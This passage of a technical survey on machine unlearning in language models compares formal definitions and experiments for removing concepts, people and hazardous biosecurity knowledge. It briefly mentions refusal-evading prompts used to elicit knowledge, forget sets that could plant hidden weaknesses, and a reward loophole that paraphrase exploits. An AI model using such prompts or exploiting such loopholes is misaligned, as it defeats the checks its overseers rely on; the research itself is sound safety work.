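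Triantafillou and colleagues' best argument is that concept removal has its own retrained reference, so it is more than a preference about outputs. Unlike record deletion, it also poses the technical problem of generalising from a few examples to the rest of a concept. They compare the difference between record deletion and concept removal to that between training, which fits a particular dataset, and learning, which extends beyond it. In one of their cases, researchers found that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the target answer but still produced paraphrases of it. This is a failure if the goal was to remove the knowledge, but may not be if the goal was to remove the influence of one text, so the result is hard to interpret without the distinction.

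The two groups barely address each other, but each has a reply. Yoon and colleagues would say that somebody has to decide which texts belong in $D_c$. They make this point about methods that use knowledge graphs to trace what follows from a fact, since people still have to choose where to stop tracing. Triantafillou and colleagues accept part of this by limiting their definition to concepts with a well-defined subset of the training data. Once that subset is fixed, though, the comparison with retraining is as objective as it is for a list of examples.

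Yoon and colleagues would tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as data unlearning and behaviour unlearning, if each came with its own guarantee and baseline. But Triantafillou and colleagues object to a similar pair of labels, "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because both tasks start by feeding data to an algorithm, so it is unclear whether such a label refers to the method or the result.

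Choosing $D_c$ is a policy decision, as Yoon and colleagues say, but not everything after it has to be. A developer can list the texts it counted as being about King and report how close the model came to one trained without them. Critics can then say whether they object to the choice of texts or to the result.

### A request in words

The request "Forget the migraine infusion we withdrew in March" contains no forget set, so for Yoon and colleagues it is a request for a policy. The developer should write the policy, test whether the model follows it, and not call the result unlearning. This approach is honest, but it gives the hospital no standard for how thoroughly the knowledge should be removed.

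Triantafillou and colleagues' definition supplies a standard, but their algorithm takes examples as input, not a written description. The definition also assumes that the examples come from the training data, which may not be true of examples written specifically for unlearning. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest broadening the definition. It could be extended further by giving the algorithm the description as well as the examples.

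The target can also differ from what the person asking wants. A model trained without any text about the infusion would have no information about either the old recommendation or the heart damage that ended it. If the hospital wants to keep the warning, $D_c$ should contain only texts that recommend the treatment. But a review article might recommend it in one paragraph and report the harm in the next. Under this definition, someone still has to set the scope by deciding which documents, or parts of documents, to leave out.

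### Abilities with no natural source

Suppose a developer is asked to make a model forget how to do long division. Even if the developer removed every worked division from the training data, the retrained model might still do it by combining subtraction with multiplication. Which further examples belong in $D_c$ is unclear, so the request falls outside Triantafillou and colleagues' definition. Yoon and colleagues can handle an ability only if the request comes with a list, as with the mathematical solutions, and without one they too would call the request policy.

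Another kind of definition does not use the retrained reference. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) represents the unwanted knowledge as a variable, such as the correct answer to a question about an invented author. True unlearning means that nobody can recover the variable from the model's outputs or from its hidden states, the activations inside it. In its analysis, suppression can leave very little information about the variable in the outputs while the amount in the hidden states stays above a fixed level. This is possible because the outputs depend on the decoder, which turns hidden states into words, and an algorithm can make the decoder ignore the information without removing it from the hidden states.

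This criterion works well for a fact such as the dose of an infusion, but poorly for a skill such as long division, which has no single answer to hide. Whether the criterion is met also depends on how someone tries to recover the information. Triantafillou and colleagues note that some guarantees about erasing concepts from representations hold only against a chosen type of predictor, such as a linear classifier.

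Some requests also conflict with the wish to keep everything else. For diffusion models, a type of image generator, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a lower limit on the damage to neighbouring concepts:

$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{L}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the damage, $\varepsilon$ measures how incomplete the erasure is, $\kappa$ measures how entangled the concept is with its neighbours, and $L$ is a positive constant. If $\kappa / L$ is 0.2, perfect erasure causes damage of at least 0.2, and accepting $\varepsilon = 0.5$ lowers the minimum to 0.1. Results from thirteen unlearning methods were consistent with this limit. Definitions based on retraining avoid the conflict because, under them, a model that is worse at related subjects is correct if leaving out $D_c$ would have made it worse. The requester may not be happy with that result.

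### Distributional unlearning

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, put the knowledge to be kept into the definition. They model the unwanted domain as a probability distribution $p_1$, from which its texts or images are samples, and the wanted domain as another, $p_2$. They then ask which unwanted samples to delete so that the distribution $p$ of the edited data is far from $p_1$ and close to $p_2$. The formal condition is

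$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is the average extra log-loss from using $p$ to predict data drawn from $q$. So $\alpha$ is the minimum amount of forgetting required, and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum collateral loss allowed. This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the one in record deletion.

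Suppose that each text is a single number. The unwanted texts follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0, the wanted ones have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means. Training on the wanted texts alone gives $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. Shifting the mean of the edited data further, to 2.45, raises $\alpha$ to 3 for an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.1. In general, the best achievable pairs satisfy

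$$\varepsilon = \left(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)}\right)^2.$$

Allouah and colleagues conclude that keeping only the wanted data is suboptimal, which departs from the definitions above. Triantafillou and colleagues define the target as a model trained on the wanted data alone, so by their definition going further would be an error.

The framework also addresses how many samples have to go. Random removal deletes unwanted samples by lot. Selective removal computes the mean of the wanted samples, ranks the unwanted ones by their distance from it, and deletes the furthest. The difference is easiest to see when the domains are close. Take 1,000 samples from each, with means of 0 and 0.5. The expected results, when the fitted model is just the mean of the remaining data, are:

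| Unwanted samples deleted | Mean of remaining data | Forgetting, $\alpha$ | Collateral loss, $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 181 at random | 0.27 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| The 181 furthest from the wanted mean | 0.38 | 0.072 | 0.007 |
| All 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 |

Selective removal mostly deletes samples below −1, which pull the mean down the most. In Allouah and colleagues' simulation of this case, selective removal had to delete 18 per cent of the unwanted samples to achieve half the forgetting of full removal, compared with 65 per cent for random removal.

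That efficiency depends on the model learning only one number, the mean, which is all that forgetting can change. A language model can learn a fact from a few documents, so the 819 unwanted documents that remain may be enough for it to learn what it was supposed to forget.

The savings were smaller on real data. To halve an image classifier's accuracy on cats, Allouah and colleagues had to delete 50 per cent of the cat pictures selectively or 80 per cent at random. To halve the share of profane comments that a toxicity classifier caught, they had to delete 85 per cent of those comments selectively or all of them at random. Deleting them all also made the classifier worse at judging comments without profanity, which is a reason to keep some. Selective deletion still had to remove half or more of a domain to halve performance on it, whereas the goal is to forget a concept by removing a small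 subset.

The framework guarantees that a model trained on the edited data will have an expected loss on the unwanted domain at least $\alpha - \delta_1$ above the best possible loss, where $\delta_1$ is the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. If the hospital's deletions only made questions about the infusion rarer and left the remaining answers unchanged, $\delta_1$ would equal $\alpha$ and the guaranteed extra loss would be zero.

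### The hypothesis-testing version

Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the divergences with a test. Imagine an auditor who receives one sample and has to decide whether it came from the edited data $p$ or the unwanted domain $p_1$. The auditor can wrongly flag edited data as unwanted, or miss a sample that really is unwanted. The trade-off function $T(p, p_1)$ gives the lowest achievable miss rate for each permitted rate of false alarms. The new condition is

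$$T(p, p_1) \le f_d \quad\text{and}\quad T(p, p_2) \ge f_c,$$

where $f_d$ and $f_c$ are benchmark curves that the developer chooses. The edited data must be at least as easy to tell from the unwanted domain as one benchmark pair of distributions, and at least as hard to tell from the wanted domain as another.

In the earlier example, with means of 0 and 2, suppose the edited data have mean 2.45 and the auditor can accept 5 per cent false alarms. The best test for telling edited data from unwanted data misses about 21 per cent of unwanted samples. For telling edited data from wanted data, the best test misses about 88 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for blind guessing. These figures are easier to interpret than divergences of 3 and 0.1. The trade-off is also simpler if $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ now measure distances between means in standard deviations. With $\Delta$ as the distance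 between the two original domains, the best achievable pairs satisfy $\alpha = \Delta + \varepsilon$, which here is 2.45 = 2 + 0.45.

Pandey and Kulkarni prove that any edited distribution that passes their test also satisfies a corresponding version of Allouah and colleagues' condition. Their framework also covers non-Gaussian distributions, including the Poisson, which suits counts such as how often a word appears in a text.

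Pandey and Kulkarni seem to contradict Allouah and colleagues about selective removal. Allouah and colleagues found that selective removal has the greatest advantage when the two domains are close. In Pandey and Kulkarni's analysis, it beats random removal only when the domains are far enough apart and the developer deletes at least about half of the unwanted samples.

Much of this difference comes from the bounds rather than the procedures. For selective removal, Pandey and Kulkarni's formula assumes that every remaining unwanted sample is as far from the wanted mean as the furthest one left. With the 181 deletions, and ignoring sampling error, it bounds the distance between the edited mean and the wanted mean at 0.68, while the actual distance is 0.12. For random removal, the formula gives 0.23, which is accurate. Their result therefore shows when selective removal has the better guarantee,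 but selective removal can have the better outcome long before that.

### Unlearning without the retained data

Some unlearning algorithms, such as gradient ascent without a retain loss, use only the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that this approach cannot always work, even for record deletion.

Their simplest example is a learner that takes labelled points on a line and returns the leftmost positive one. If one dataset has positive points at 3, 4 and 95, and another has them at 3, 90 and 95, both produce the model "3". After the point at 3 is deleted, retraining gives 4 on the first dataset and 90 on the second. The unlearning algorithm receives the same model and the same forget set in both cases, so it must return the same answer, or the same distribution of answers, which cannot be close to both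 4 and 90.

For the general theorem, Radić and colleagues measure closeness with the Rényi divergence, another way of comparing distributions. They also require that an empty deletion request leave the model nearly unchanged, since an algorithm could otherwise pass by always returning the same useless model. If $N$ datasets produce the same model but their retrained models are well separated, no algorithm can achieve an $\varepsilon$ much below $\log N$. For a standard support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible margin, no finite $\varepsilon$ works for all datasets and requests.

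The remedy is to store more information during training, and they calculate how much more. When the leftmost-point learner is trained on 1,000 points from about a million possible positions, its ordinary output carries about 10 bits of information about the data. Supporting nearly exact deletion of up to 100 points requires about 1,000 bits. In another construction, a ridge regression fits coefficients of exactly zero to every dataset considered. The model therefore contains no information about its training data, but deletion still requires storing an amount of information proportional to the size of the dataset.

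Large language models memorise far more than these learners do, so the theorems don't show that forgetting is impossible for them. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could use what such models memorise to delete data with a certificate, and they have not calculated the bounds for modern architectures. An algorithm can also use a substitute for the missing data. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) uses a surrogate dataset. Wikipedia text, often used as a retain set for language models, has a similar role but provides no certificate.

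The argument extends to concepts. Two training corpora could produce the same model and contain the same sixty examples about the infusion, but differ in their other text about it and about other migraine treatments. Retraining on each corpus without the concept would then produce different models, and an algorithm given only the original model and the sixty examples could not determine which one to approximate.

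### What real requests lack

Both versions of distributional unlearning start with samples already labelled as unwanted or wanted. Allouah and colleagues labelled theirs using keywords and image classes, and they call identifying such samples in the wild a separate challenge. When the request is made in words, finding the samples is most of the work. They suggest that people could search directly for the few samples that matter most, but their own method finds those by ranking an existing pool.

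The theorems also assume that samples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Texts about a medical treatment aren't independent, because they quote and summarise one another, and one guideline may have shaped hundreds of later articles. The number of documents is therefore a poor guide to how many independent sources a model had, and measuring each document's distance from an average one doesn't reliably show which of them the model learned the treatment's dose from.

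Most requests also lack a retrained model to use as a reference. In that case, Yoon and colleagues recommend using a substitute and stating what it is, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before training on the unwanted data. An earlier checkpoint works for the hospital's own fine-tuning documents but not for the journal articles, which were mixed in with the rest of the original training data.

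The impossibility results also assume a stronger guarantee than a requester needs. They apply to algorithms that must work for every possible dataset and every permitted deletion, and the proofs use the worst combination. The hospital has only one model and one treatment to remove, which may be much easier than the worst case.

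## Experiments that start from a name or a short description

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, the Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, forget the Harry Potter novels. They first considered gradient ascent but found it unpromising, because lowering the probability of "Harry" in a passage such as "Hello. My name is Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. Instead, they trained the model towards the words that a model without the novels would have predicted. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books and gave each a bland substitute, so that Hogwarts became Mystic Academy and Quidditch became Skyball. The original model predicted each next word of the altered text, and the researchers fine-tuned it to make the same predictions on the real text.

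They combined this with a second source of bland predictions. They trained a copy of the model further on the novels and looked at which words it now scored higher. With $v$ for a model's scores over possible next words, the bland scores are

$$v_{\text{bland}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{extra-trained}} - v_{\text{original}}),$$

which pushes down exactly the words that more Harry Potter made likelier. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training. After 120 steps the probability that "Harry Potter studies" continues with "magic" had fallen from 22 per cent to zero, and accuracy on a hard science quiz had slipped only from 43.9 to 41.6 per cent. The model now described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. Others soon found gaps. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argued that the removal was harder than reported,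 and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) got correct answers about Harry, Dumbledore and Snape by asking in Russian.

The experiment also needed the full text of the novels. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that supplies only a model and a target such as "Forgetting Stephen King", usually with a brief description to avoid ambiguity. It provides no forget set or retain set. The targets are 200 famous people, picked by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. GPT-4 drafted questions from those pages, and Jin and colleagues kept the ones that Llama 3 8B could already answer. That left 13,131 test items: 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, which test a fact indirectly, for instance by asking who wrote both *Misery* and *The Shining*. Another 11,379 items test neighbours,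 which are closely related subjects that the model should still know.

Jin and colleagues suggested starting without data by having the model write texts about the target and using those as the forget set. Of the six methods they tried, gradient ascent, NPO and a plain instruction in the prompt did relatively well, but models that failed direct questions often revealed the same knowledge when asked to fill in blanks or given adversarial prompts. Their knowledge of the target's neighbours also got worse. When the task was to forget many people at once, gradient ascent began to badly damage the model at 30 targets. Training the model to answer "I don't know" was more stable.

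### Another model writes the forget set

Zhu and colleagues' pipeline needs only the name of a domain, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, then writes a kind of textbook:

1. It divides the domain into 10 subdomains.
2. For each subdomain it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. That makes 800 bullet points.
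3. It expands every bullet point into five short chapters, 4,000 in all.
4. A script splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

The first two steps add variety. When Zhu and colleagues removed them and asked for chapters directly, the sentences overlapped much more. Their combined score, which weighs forgetting against collateral loss, fell from 17.8 to 14.2 on biosecurity but barely changed on cybersecurity.

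They compared the textbook with three other forget sets. The expert set consists of the documents that came with WMDP. For the keyword set, GPT-4o-mini listed key facts about the domain, and for the filtered set it picked out relevant passages from two large public text collections. They ran each set through three algorithms: RMU, a related method called representation rerouting (RR), and ELM, which trains a model towards a rescored version of its own predictions. The table gives the percentage of WMDP biosecurity questions answered correctly after unlearning. Guessing would score 25.

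| Model and algorithm | Expert | Textbook | Filtered | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (67.5 before), RMU | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 45.7 |
| Mistral 7B, RR | 28.0 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Mistral 7B, ELM | 32.3 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 8B (71.0 before), RMU | 27.8 | 49.2 | 56.7 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, RR | 29.2 | 37.7 | 26.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 56.7 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

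On Mistral, the textbook worked nearly as well as the expert set. But on Llama 3 with RMU, the expert set lowered accuracy almost to the level of guessing, the textbook lowered it about halfway there, and the keyword set had no effect. The textbook run left the model's score on school maths problems unchanged at about 75 per cent, while the expert run cut it to 66.

Some of the filtered set's low numbers are misleading. With RR on Mistral, the filtered set reduced MMLU from 59.6 to 28.6, so the model lost most of its academic knowledge as well. Averaged over the six runs, the combined score is 22.4 for the expert set, 17.8 for the textbook, 14.5 for the filtered set and 8.7 for the keywords.

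The order changes on cybersecurity, where the textbook averages 17.3 and the expert set 15.0. The difference comes from a single run, RR on Mistral, in which the expert set cut the model's maths score from 50.2 per cent to 3.7. Without that pairing of model and algorithm, the expert set is slightly ahead.

Most surprisingly, the textbook worked better as a forget set than the Harry Potter novels themselves. When Zhu and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3 with excerpts from the novels, accuracy on a Harry Potter quiz fell from 75.6 to 36.8 per cent, but maths accuracy also fell, from 75.3 to 20.6 per cent. With a textbook about the novels, quiz accuracy fell further, to 26.2 per cent, and maths accuracy only fell to 73.3. A likely reason is that most sentences in a novel are ordinary English, which is also why Eldan and Russinovich gave up on gradient ascent. Most sentences in the textbook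 state facts about the novels.

Zhu and colleagues used test questions as well as a domain name, however. For each forget set, they tried many settings of each algorithm (72 combinations for RMU, counting random seeds) and reported the three that scored best in trials that already included the WMDP or Harry Potter questions. Someone who submits only a name has no such questions to use in choosing settings. The hospital with the withdrawn migraine infusion would have to write its own, and would then have something close to an example dataset.

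### The target model lists what it knows

An outside model can only write about what it learned in training, and GPT-4o-mini was not trained on the hospital's discharge letters. Zhu and colleagues tested having the target model write the textbook instead. Mistral's textbooks worked as well as GPT-4o-mini's or better, but Llama 3's biosecurity textbook worked less well on Llama 3 than GPT-4o-mini's did.

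In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) base their method on the target model's own answers. A knowledge triplet is a fact in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). They define a concept as all the triplets in the model that contain the target's name. The model has forgotten the concept if it never completes one of these triplets unless the prompt already contained it. Nobody can check every prompt, so they test whether the model avoids producing the name when given facts about the target, and the facts when given the name.

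Take the hospital's infusion, with invented details. Asked for what it knows in triplet form, the model returns:

- (infusion, treats, migraine)
- (infusion, runs over, two hours)
- (infusion, dates from, 1911)

A frozen copy of the original model accepts the first two triplets and rejects the third, which the program drops. The program then turns the first triplet into a sentence and splits it into "The infusion" and "treats migraine". The loss is the log-probability of the second part given the first. If that probability is 0.2, the loss is −1.6, and after gradient ascent lowers it to 0.002, the loss is −6.2. In the next round, the program prompts the partly unlearned model again. The model may now output "relieves severe headaches" instead of "treats migraine", and the program then targets that phrase.

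A second loss does the same to whole paragraphs, which the original model wrote at the start in reply to "Tell me about the infusion." The program alternates between the two losses. Neither provides a way to remove some facts about the infusion and keep others. The triplet (infusion, can damage, heart) contains the name too, so by this definition it belongs to the concept and must be forgotten, along with the warning the hospital wanted to keep.

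Yamashita and colleagues tested this on 30 real people, one at a time, using only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Accuracy about the target fell to zero, but that is less impressive than it sounds, because they checked the scores every five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded the first check at which both had reached zero. Plain gradient ascent on the person's Wikipedia article got there as well. The scores that separate the methods are for 20 other people, chosen at random. For Mistral 7B, in per cent:

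| Method | Naming other people | Facts about other people | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 100 | 62.2 |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 9.3 | 12.4 | 45.0 |
| NPO on Wikipedia text | 11.2 | 31.4 | 57.1 |
| Triplets and paragraphs, gradient ascent | 69.8 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Triplets and paragraphs, NPO | 68.9 | 84.5 | 59.9 |

This is a large improvement, but over a very poor baseline. After the model forgot one person, it still failed three in ten naming questions about people with no particular connection to that person. Llama 3.1 failed half. Neither loss function protects other knowledge, so a retain set might have helped.

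With triplets alone, Mistral lost most of the facts about the target but still produced the target's name on 80 per cent of the naming questions. With paragraphs alone, it lost everything about the target, but its accuracy on naming other people dropped to 17 per cent.

Mistral forgot all the test facts it had known, although the triplets it produced during unlearning covered only 38 per cent of them. The forgetting therefore spread well beyond the triplets, which probably also explains some of the damage to the model's knowledge of other people. Yamashita and colleagues raised coverage to 88 per cent by prompting with a ready-made list of relations, such as birthplace or occupation. This also reduced the damage to knowledge of other people, and on Llama 3.1, accuracy at naming them rose from 49 to 67 per cent. The triplets' accuracy mattered less than their coverage. About a third of Mistral's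 triplets were false, but using GPT-4o to remove the false ones brought no gain, though it did help on Llama 3.1.

### Knowledge that a direct question misses

A ready-made list of relations works for famous people, but it is harder to write one for a whole subject. A model may also leave out things that it would produce in another context. BiForget, the method in *From Domains to Instances*, first has the target model list the facts, ideas or characters central to the domain, then addresses these problems in two stages.

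The first stage, which is seed-guided, puts each listed item into question templates, collects the model's answers at various levels of randomness, and discards any that stray from the subject. It stops once new answers no longer add variety. The second stage, which is adversarial, uses 1,000 prompts of the kind people use to get round a model's refusals. *From Domains to Instances* gives the example of a fictional scene whose character wants to learn about the domain. This stage also has the model write question-answer pairs and keeps those in which even the least likely words get a high probability, a sign that the model memorised them. The target model produces all of the data, although GPT-5 wrote the templates. For Harry Potter, the whole process took about five hours on one graphics processor.

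On Llama 3 with RMU, BiForget's forget set did slightly better than the experts' set. It lowered biosecurity accuracy from 71.1 to 26.5 per cent and MMLU accuracy from 63.8 to 62.7 per cent, while the experts' set lowered them to 28.4 and 59.1. A textbook set in the style of Zhu and colleagues lowered them to 33.0 and 45.0.

That last result doesn't fit well with Zhu and colleagues' own, in which the textbook left the same model at 49.2 on biosecurity and did little harm elsewhere. The two papers also disagree about ELM with the expert set on Llama 3, which left biosecurity accuracy at 56.7 in one and 32.2 in the other. Differences in the settings could explain this, since a stronger update makes the model forget more but also does more damage to its other abilities. Whatever the cause, these gaps of 16 and 24 points between runs of nominally the same experiment are larger than most of the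 gaps between forget sets that the papers report, so the ranking of the sets is less certain than scores given to one decimal place make it look.

The Harry Potter results include a reference model retrained without the books, which is rare when the target is a concept. The reference scored 74.5 on the retain set, while no unlearned model scored above 21, whichever forget set it used. BiForget's forget set usually did the least damage. Its best run scored 20.8, compared with 14.5 for the novels and 9.3 for the textbook under the same algorithm. The evidence for the adversarial stage is weaker still. Removing that stage moved a measure of privacy leakage further from the reference, from −15.1 to −24.5 (anything within 5 of zero counts as a match). But that test used plain gradient ascent, which had already brought the retain-set score to zero, so it doesn't show whether the adversarial stage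 helps when the model is still usable.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, add a security argument for asking the target model. A forget set from a member of the public can leak the secrets inside it. It can also contain somebody else's data, or text designed to plant a hidden weakness, and a company would struggle to spot either. A name, or a sentence such as "Taylor Swift is a renowned American singer-songwriter", is much easier to check. (A company would still have to check that the person asking is entitled to ask, of course.)

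Their method, MAGE, builds what they call a memory graph. The program asks the model about the target ten times and extracts the people, works and events in each answer. An item's score is the share of answers that mention it:

$$s(v) = \frac{\text{answers that mention } v}{10}.$$

The album *1989* scores 0.7 if seven of ten answers about Taylor Swift mention it. For famous people, the program keeps anything that scores at least 0.2, on the assumption that made-up items rarely repeat. It then queries the model about the target again in connection with each item it kept, to find further items. An arrow from one item to another is weighted by the second item's share of everything that came up in answers about the first.

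The program makes training data by taking random walks through the graph from the target, favouring heavy arrows and items it has not yet visited. For each pair of neighbouring items on a walk, the model writes a question whose answer is the target, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" The loss applies only to the answer. Walks that avoid the target provide a set of neighbours to protect, such as Ed Sheeran, and the model writes questions with those neighbours as answers.

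Li and colleagues compared MAGE with RWKU's own data, with ELUDe, in which GPT-4o writes questions from Wikipedia, and with DirectQA, in which the target model writes questions and answers about the person and checks them itself. They used Llama 2 7B and eight people. RWKU scores an answer by how much of the correct wording it contains, from 0 to 1. With NPO as the algorithm:

| Forget set | Target (0.68 before) | Neighbours (0.69 before) | General trivia (0.41 before) |
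|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| ELUDe | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| DirectQA | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| MAGE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

DirectQA had no effect, so asking a model once for everything it knows isn't enough. MAGE matched a method that used Wikipedia and a stronger model, which supports the claim that outside data is unnecessary. The claim that MAGE preserves the model's usefulness has weaker support, because the model lost half of its knowledge of the target but also two fifths of its knowledge of neighbours and more than half of its general trivia. Gradient ascent caused less forgetting and less damage. With MAGE's data, the target score fell to 0.54, neighbours to 0.64 and trivia to 0.30.

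In one check, they had GPT-4 mark each question-answer pair as true or false and built forget sets ranging from no true pairs to only true ones. The share of true pairs made almost no difference to the result. If false statements about a person work as well as true ones, the update can't be removing the listed facts one by one. Every MAGE question has the target's name as its answer, so the simplest explanation is that the model learns not to produce the name. This would also fit the gradient ascent results, where scores fell from 0.67 to 0.43 on direct questions but only from 0.68 to 0.64 on fill-in-the-blank items.

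### Rewarding answers that avoid a list of words

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular texts. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) introduces PURGE, which instead has the model write its own answers and rewards those that avoid the subject. PURGE uses a list of 50 terms per target, which for Stephen King might include *Carrie* and *The Shining*. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains none of the terms and 0 otherwise.

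The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, was developed for teaching models to reason about problems with checkable solutions. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each reward $\varphi$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A = \frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose one of four answers avoids the terms and gets a reward of 1, while the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The answer that avoids the terms gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so the update makes the words in that answer more likely and the words in the others less likely. If all four answers mention a term, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version.

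They tested PURGE on RWKU with Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Scores are again the share of the correct wording, and the first three columns should be low:

| Method | Blanks | Questions | Adversarial | Neighbours (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
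| NPO | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| PURGE | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

PURGE preserved neighbouring knowledge and produced the most fluent text of any method, but it left most of the target knowledge in place. NPO removed more than twice as much, but lowered scores on neighbouring knowledge by about eight points. When Zaradoukas and colleagues tested three sizes of another model, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the larger ones forgot less.

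The PURGE paper emphasises how little data the method needs. Its forget sets used 22 times fewer tokens than those for gradient ascent and NPO, and 46 times fewer than those for direct preference optimisation. This count leaves out the answers that the model has to generate throughout training. Producing the list of terms also took more than a name. The researchers started from questions that RWKU supplies, had GPT-4 extract terms from the model's answers, and checked the results by hand.

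Their paper also proves a weak limit on leakage, the chance that the model uses a forbidden term. Under the assumption they consider closest to practice, that some of the original model's behaviour keeps mixing back in, the theorem guarantees only that after long training the model leaks no more than the original did. A second theorem caps the loss of usefulness at about 16 points, given how far their models moved from the original.

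The reward has an obvious loophole, which they acknowledge. It checks only for listed terms, so a paraphrase that avoids them gets the full reward. A model could recommend "the drip we used to give for bad migraines" without penalty unless someone had listed that phrase. Checking words is closer to what's needed when the request is only that a person's name stop appearing.

### A description as the training signal

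All of these methods turn the name into facts, sentences or terms and then train against them. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) presents Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which uses the description more directly. A language model can classify a text as sounding like the work of an expert or a novice, and ELM uses that classification to choose which words to make less likely.

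Let $c_-$ be a description of a writer with the unwanted knowledge, for example "an expert in virology", and $c_+$ a description of one without it, such as "a novice in virology". If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability for the next word $x$, the new target is

$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\left(\frac{p(c_+ \mid x)}{p(c_- \mid x)}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. The fraction is large for words that point to a novice and small for words that point to an expert. Nobody has to train a separate classifier to compute it. By Bayes' rule the fraction is proportional to $p(x \mid c_+)/p(x \mid c_-)$, so it is enough to run the original model twice, once with each description in the prompt, and divide.

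Suppose the model is completing a sentence about the infusion's dose and gives the correct figure a probability of 0.6. This rises to 0.8 with the expert description in the prompt and falls to 0.2 with the novice description. If $\eta = 1$, the correct figure's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15, and the weight of everything else becomes 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the correct figure a probability of about 0.09.

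ELM then trains a low-rank adapter on three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}.$$

The first term pulls the model's predictions on texts about the subject towards $p^*$. The second keeps its predictions on other texts as they were. The third keeps its writing coherent when someone asks about the erased subject, where an RMU model tends to produce nonsense. In the 2024 version of *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, ELM reduced several models' accuracy on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions to close to chance. These models also wrote more fluently about the erased subjects than models treated with RMU or RepNoise, another method that works on internal representations. On larger models, the third term was unnecessary.

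ELM still needs a forget set as well as a description, because it works by rescoring the next words of existing passages. Zhu and colleagues could therefore run it with four different sets, and its results on Mistral ranged from 30.6 to 52.2 per cent depending on the set. The description replaces the judgement about which words in a passage carry the knowledge. This is an advantage over gradient ascent, which treats "my name is" and "Hogwarts" alike. ELM also depends on the model being able to imitate a novice, which seems reasonable for a broad field such as virology. It is less clear what "a novice in Stephen King" would get wrong, and the idea of a novice doesn't apply to a home address.

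### Obscure people and facts the model will not recite

None of these experiments tested whether a model can forget a private individual. RWKU chose its people by popularity and kept only questions that Llama 3 could answer. Yamashita and colleagues used people with Wikipedia articles and kept only questions that the model got right. Those are sensible ways to measure forgetting, since researchers can't observe the loss of a fact that the model never produced. But they select for knowledge that a model readily produces, and every method that asks the target model what it knows depends on the model producing it.

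MAGE's filter can miss facts that the model rarely states, because it keeps only items that appear in at least two of ten answers. A fact that appears in one answer in twenty has only about a 9 per cent chance of passing, yet if a hundred people later ask about the same person, about five of them will read it. Asking more questions and lowering the threshold would catch more such facts, but also more false statements. These may do little harm to the forgetting, if the result of MAGE's own test with false statements also holds for obscure people.

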